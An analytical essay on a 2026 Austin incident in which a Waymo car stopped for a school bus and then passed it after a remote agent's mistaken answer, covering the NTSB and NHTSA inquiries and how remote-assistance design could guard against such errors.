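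Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

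Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car had stopped, and it sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed heading east, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

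The car had taken the right precaution without help, but the human's answer seems to have overridden it. If the car had waited for the bus to fold its stop arms, it would have obeyed Texas law.

The morning was clear and the road dry, but NTSB's account does not describe the agent's display, how long the agent looked at it or what other replies were available, so it doesn't establish why the answer was wrong. The wording of the prompt could have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the agent took it for an ordinary bus or thought its signals were off. Two separate questions would at least have recorded which fact the agent got wrong.

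The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gave an estimate of 12 to 14 months for the investigation, which began in January 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects it to take 12 to 24 months, so the final report could arrive as late as early 2028. The report's recommendations will not be binding.

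Other Waymo cars passed school buses for what looks like a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted that December, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on before the bus turned off its lights or folded its stop arm. It also mentions features Waymo designed to avoid delaying public buses and school buses. A software fix for that behaviour would not necessarily stop a car from driving on after an agent gives a wrong answer.

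Waymo said it had finished updating the affected cars in November 2025, two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after that update. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency has not announced an outcome.

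Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. NHTSA could make its findings much more useful by separating violations that followed an agent's answer from those in which the software moved off unprompted.

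### What the vehicle can reject

Waymo calls its remote assistance arrangement "advice, not control". A vehicle's ability to reject unsafe advice protects against some mistakes by remote agents. If an agent draws a path through a parked van that is on the object list, a car that validates paths can refuse to follow it.

However, the car can test a path only against the information its software has. If the test uses an object list that lacks the ladder, the car will accept a path over the ladder whenever it would accept the same path on an empty road.

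With perception modification the test is weaker still, because it runs on m(f(s)), from which the operator has already removed the object. The test deliberately uses this output, because otherwise the car could never drive through a phantom object. Le Large and colleagues mention a verification step that allows only valid and safe commands. But if that step treated the smoke from the manhole as solid, it would block the trajectory the operator had just approved, so the car has to rely on the operator for that object.

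Suppose, for illustration, that agents give a car unsafe advice 100 times. The car has correctly identified the hazard in 80 cases and rejects the advice in 76 of them. It has missed or misread the hazard in the other 20 and follows the advice every time. So 20 of the 24 pieces of unsafe advice it follows involve hazards it missed or misread. The real proportion could be higher, because cars tend to request help where their perception is already in doubt.

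In Austin, the agent's answer concerned the very fact the car would have needed in order to reject it. The software could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Let b be the probability it assigned to an active school bus before the reply, w the chance that an agent wrongly answers "No" when there is one, and u the chance that an agent correctly answers "No" when there isn't. After a "No",

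odds of an active school bus = b/(1 − b) × w/u

If b is 0.9, w is 0.02 and u is 0.98, the odds are 0.18 to 1, or a probability of about 16%. A car should clearly keep waiting at 16%, even though the agent in this example is right 98% of the time. If b were 0.5, the same answer would lower the probability to about 2%. The formula assumes that agents' mistakes are unrelated to whatever made the software uncertain. In its account, the NTSB does not give the probability Waymo's software had assigned or explain how the software used the reply.

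A company could also let the car accept a "yes" at once, since that keeps the car where it is, but require a second agent to agree to a "no", which releases it. Suppose 95% of active school buses are easy to judge and each agent gets 0.2% of these wrong, while for the other 5% each agent is wrong 20% of the time. One agent would wrongly release the car in about 1.2% of cases. Requiring two agents to agree would cut that sixfold, to 0.2%. If their errors were unrelated, the rate would be 0.014%, but both agents struggle with the same pictures.

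Asking for *advice* may also be a mistake when waiting would do little harm. If the car had stayed put until the vehicle ahead moved or folded its stop arms, mistaking that vehicle for a school bus would have caused a delay of perhaps a minute. *What is worse than a back seat driver* (2026), a synthesis of research on remote vehicle operation, argues that some remote roles should be constrained or avoided. A role in which one person's answer can release a car from a legal duty to stop is a reasonable candidate.

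If a separate collision checker like Zoox's detected the ladder, it could veto a path over it, whatever the agent had drawn. It could also veto a path through a phantom that both systems had detected, and the operator would then need a way to override both. A collision checker might not have helped in Austin, though, because six vehicles drove past the bus without hitting anything. The law requires drivers to stop because a child might step into the road.
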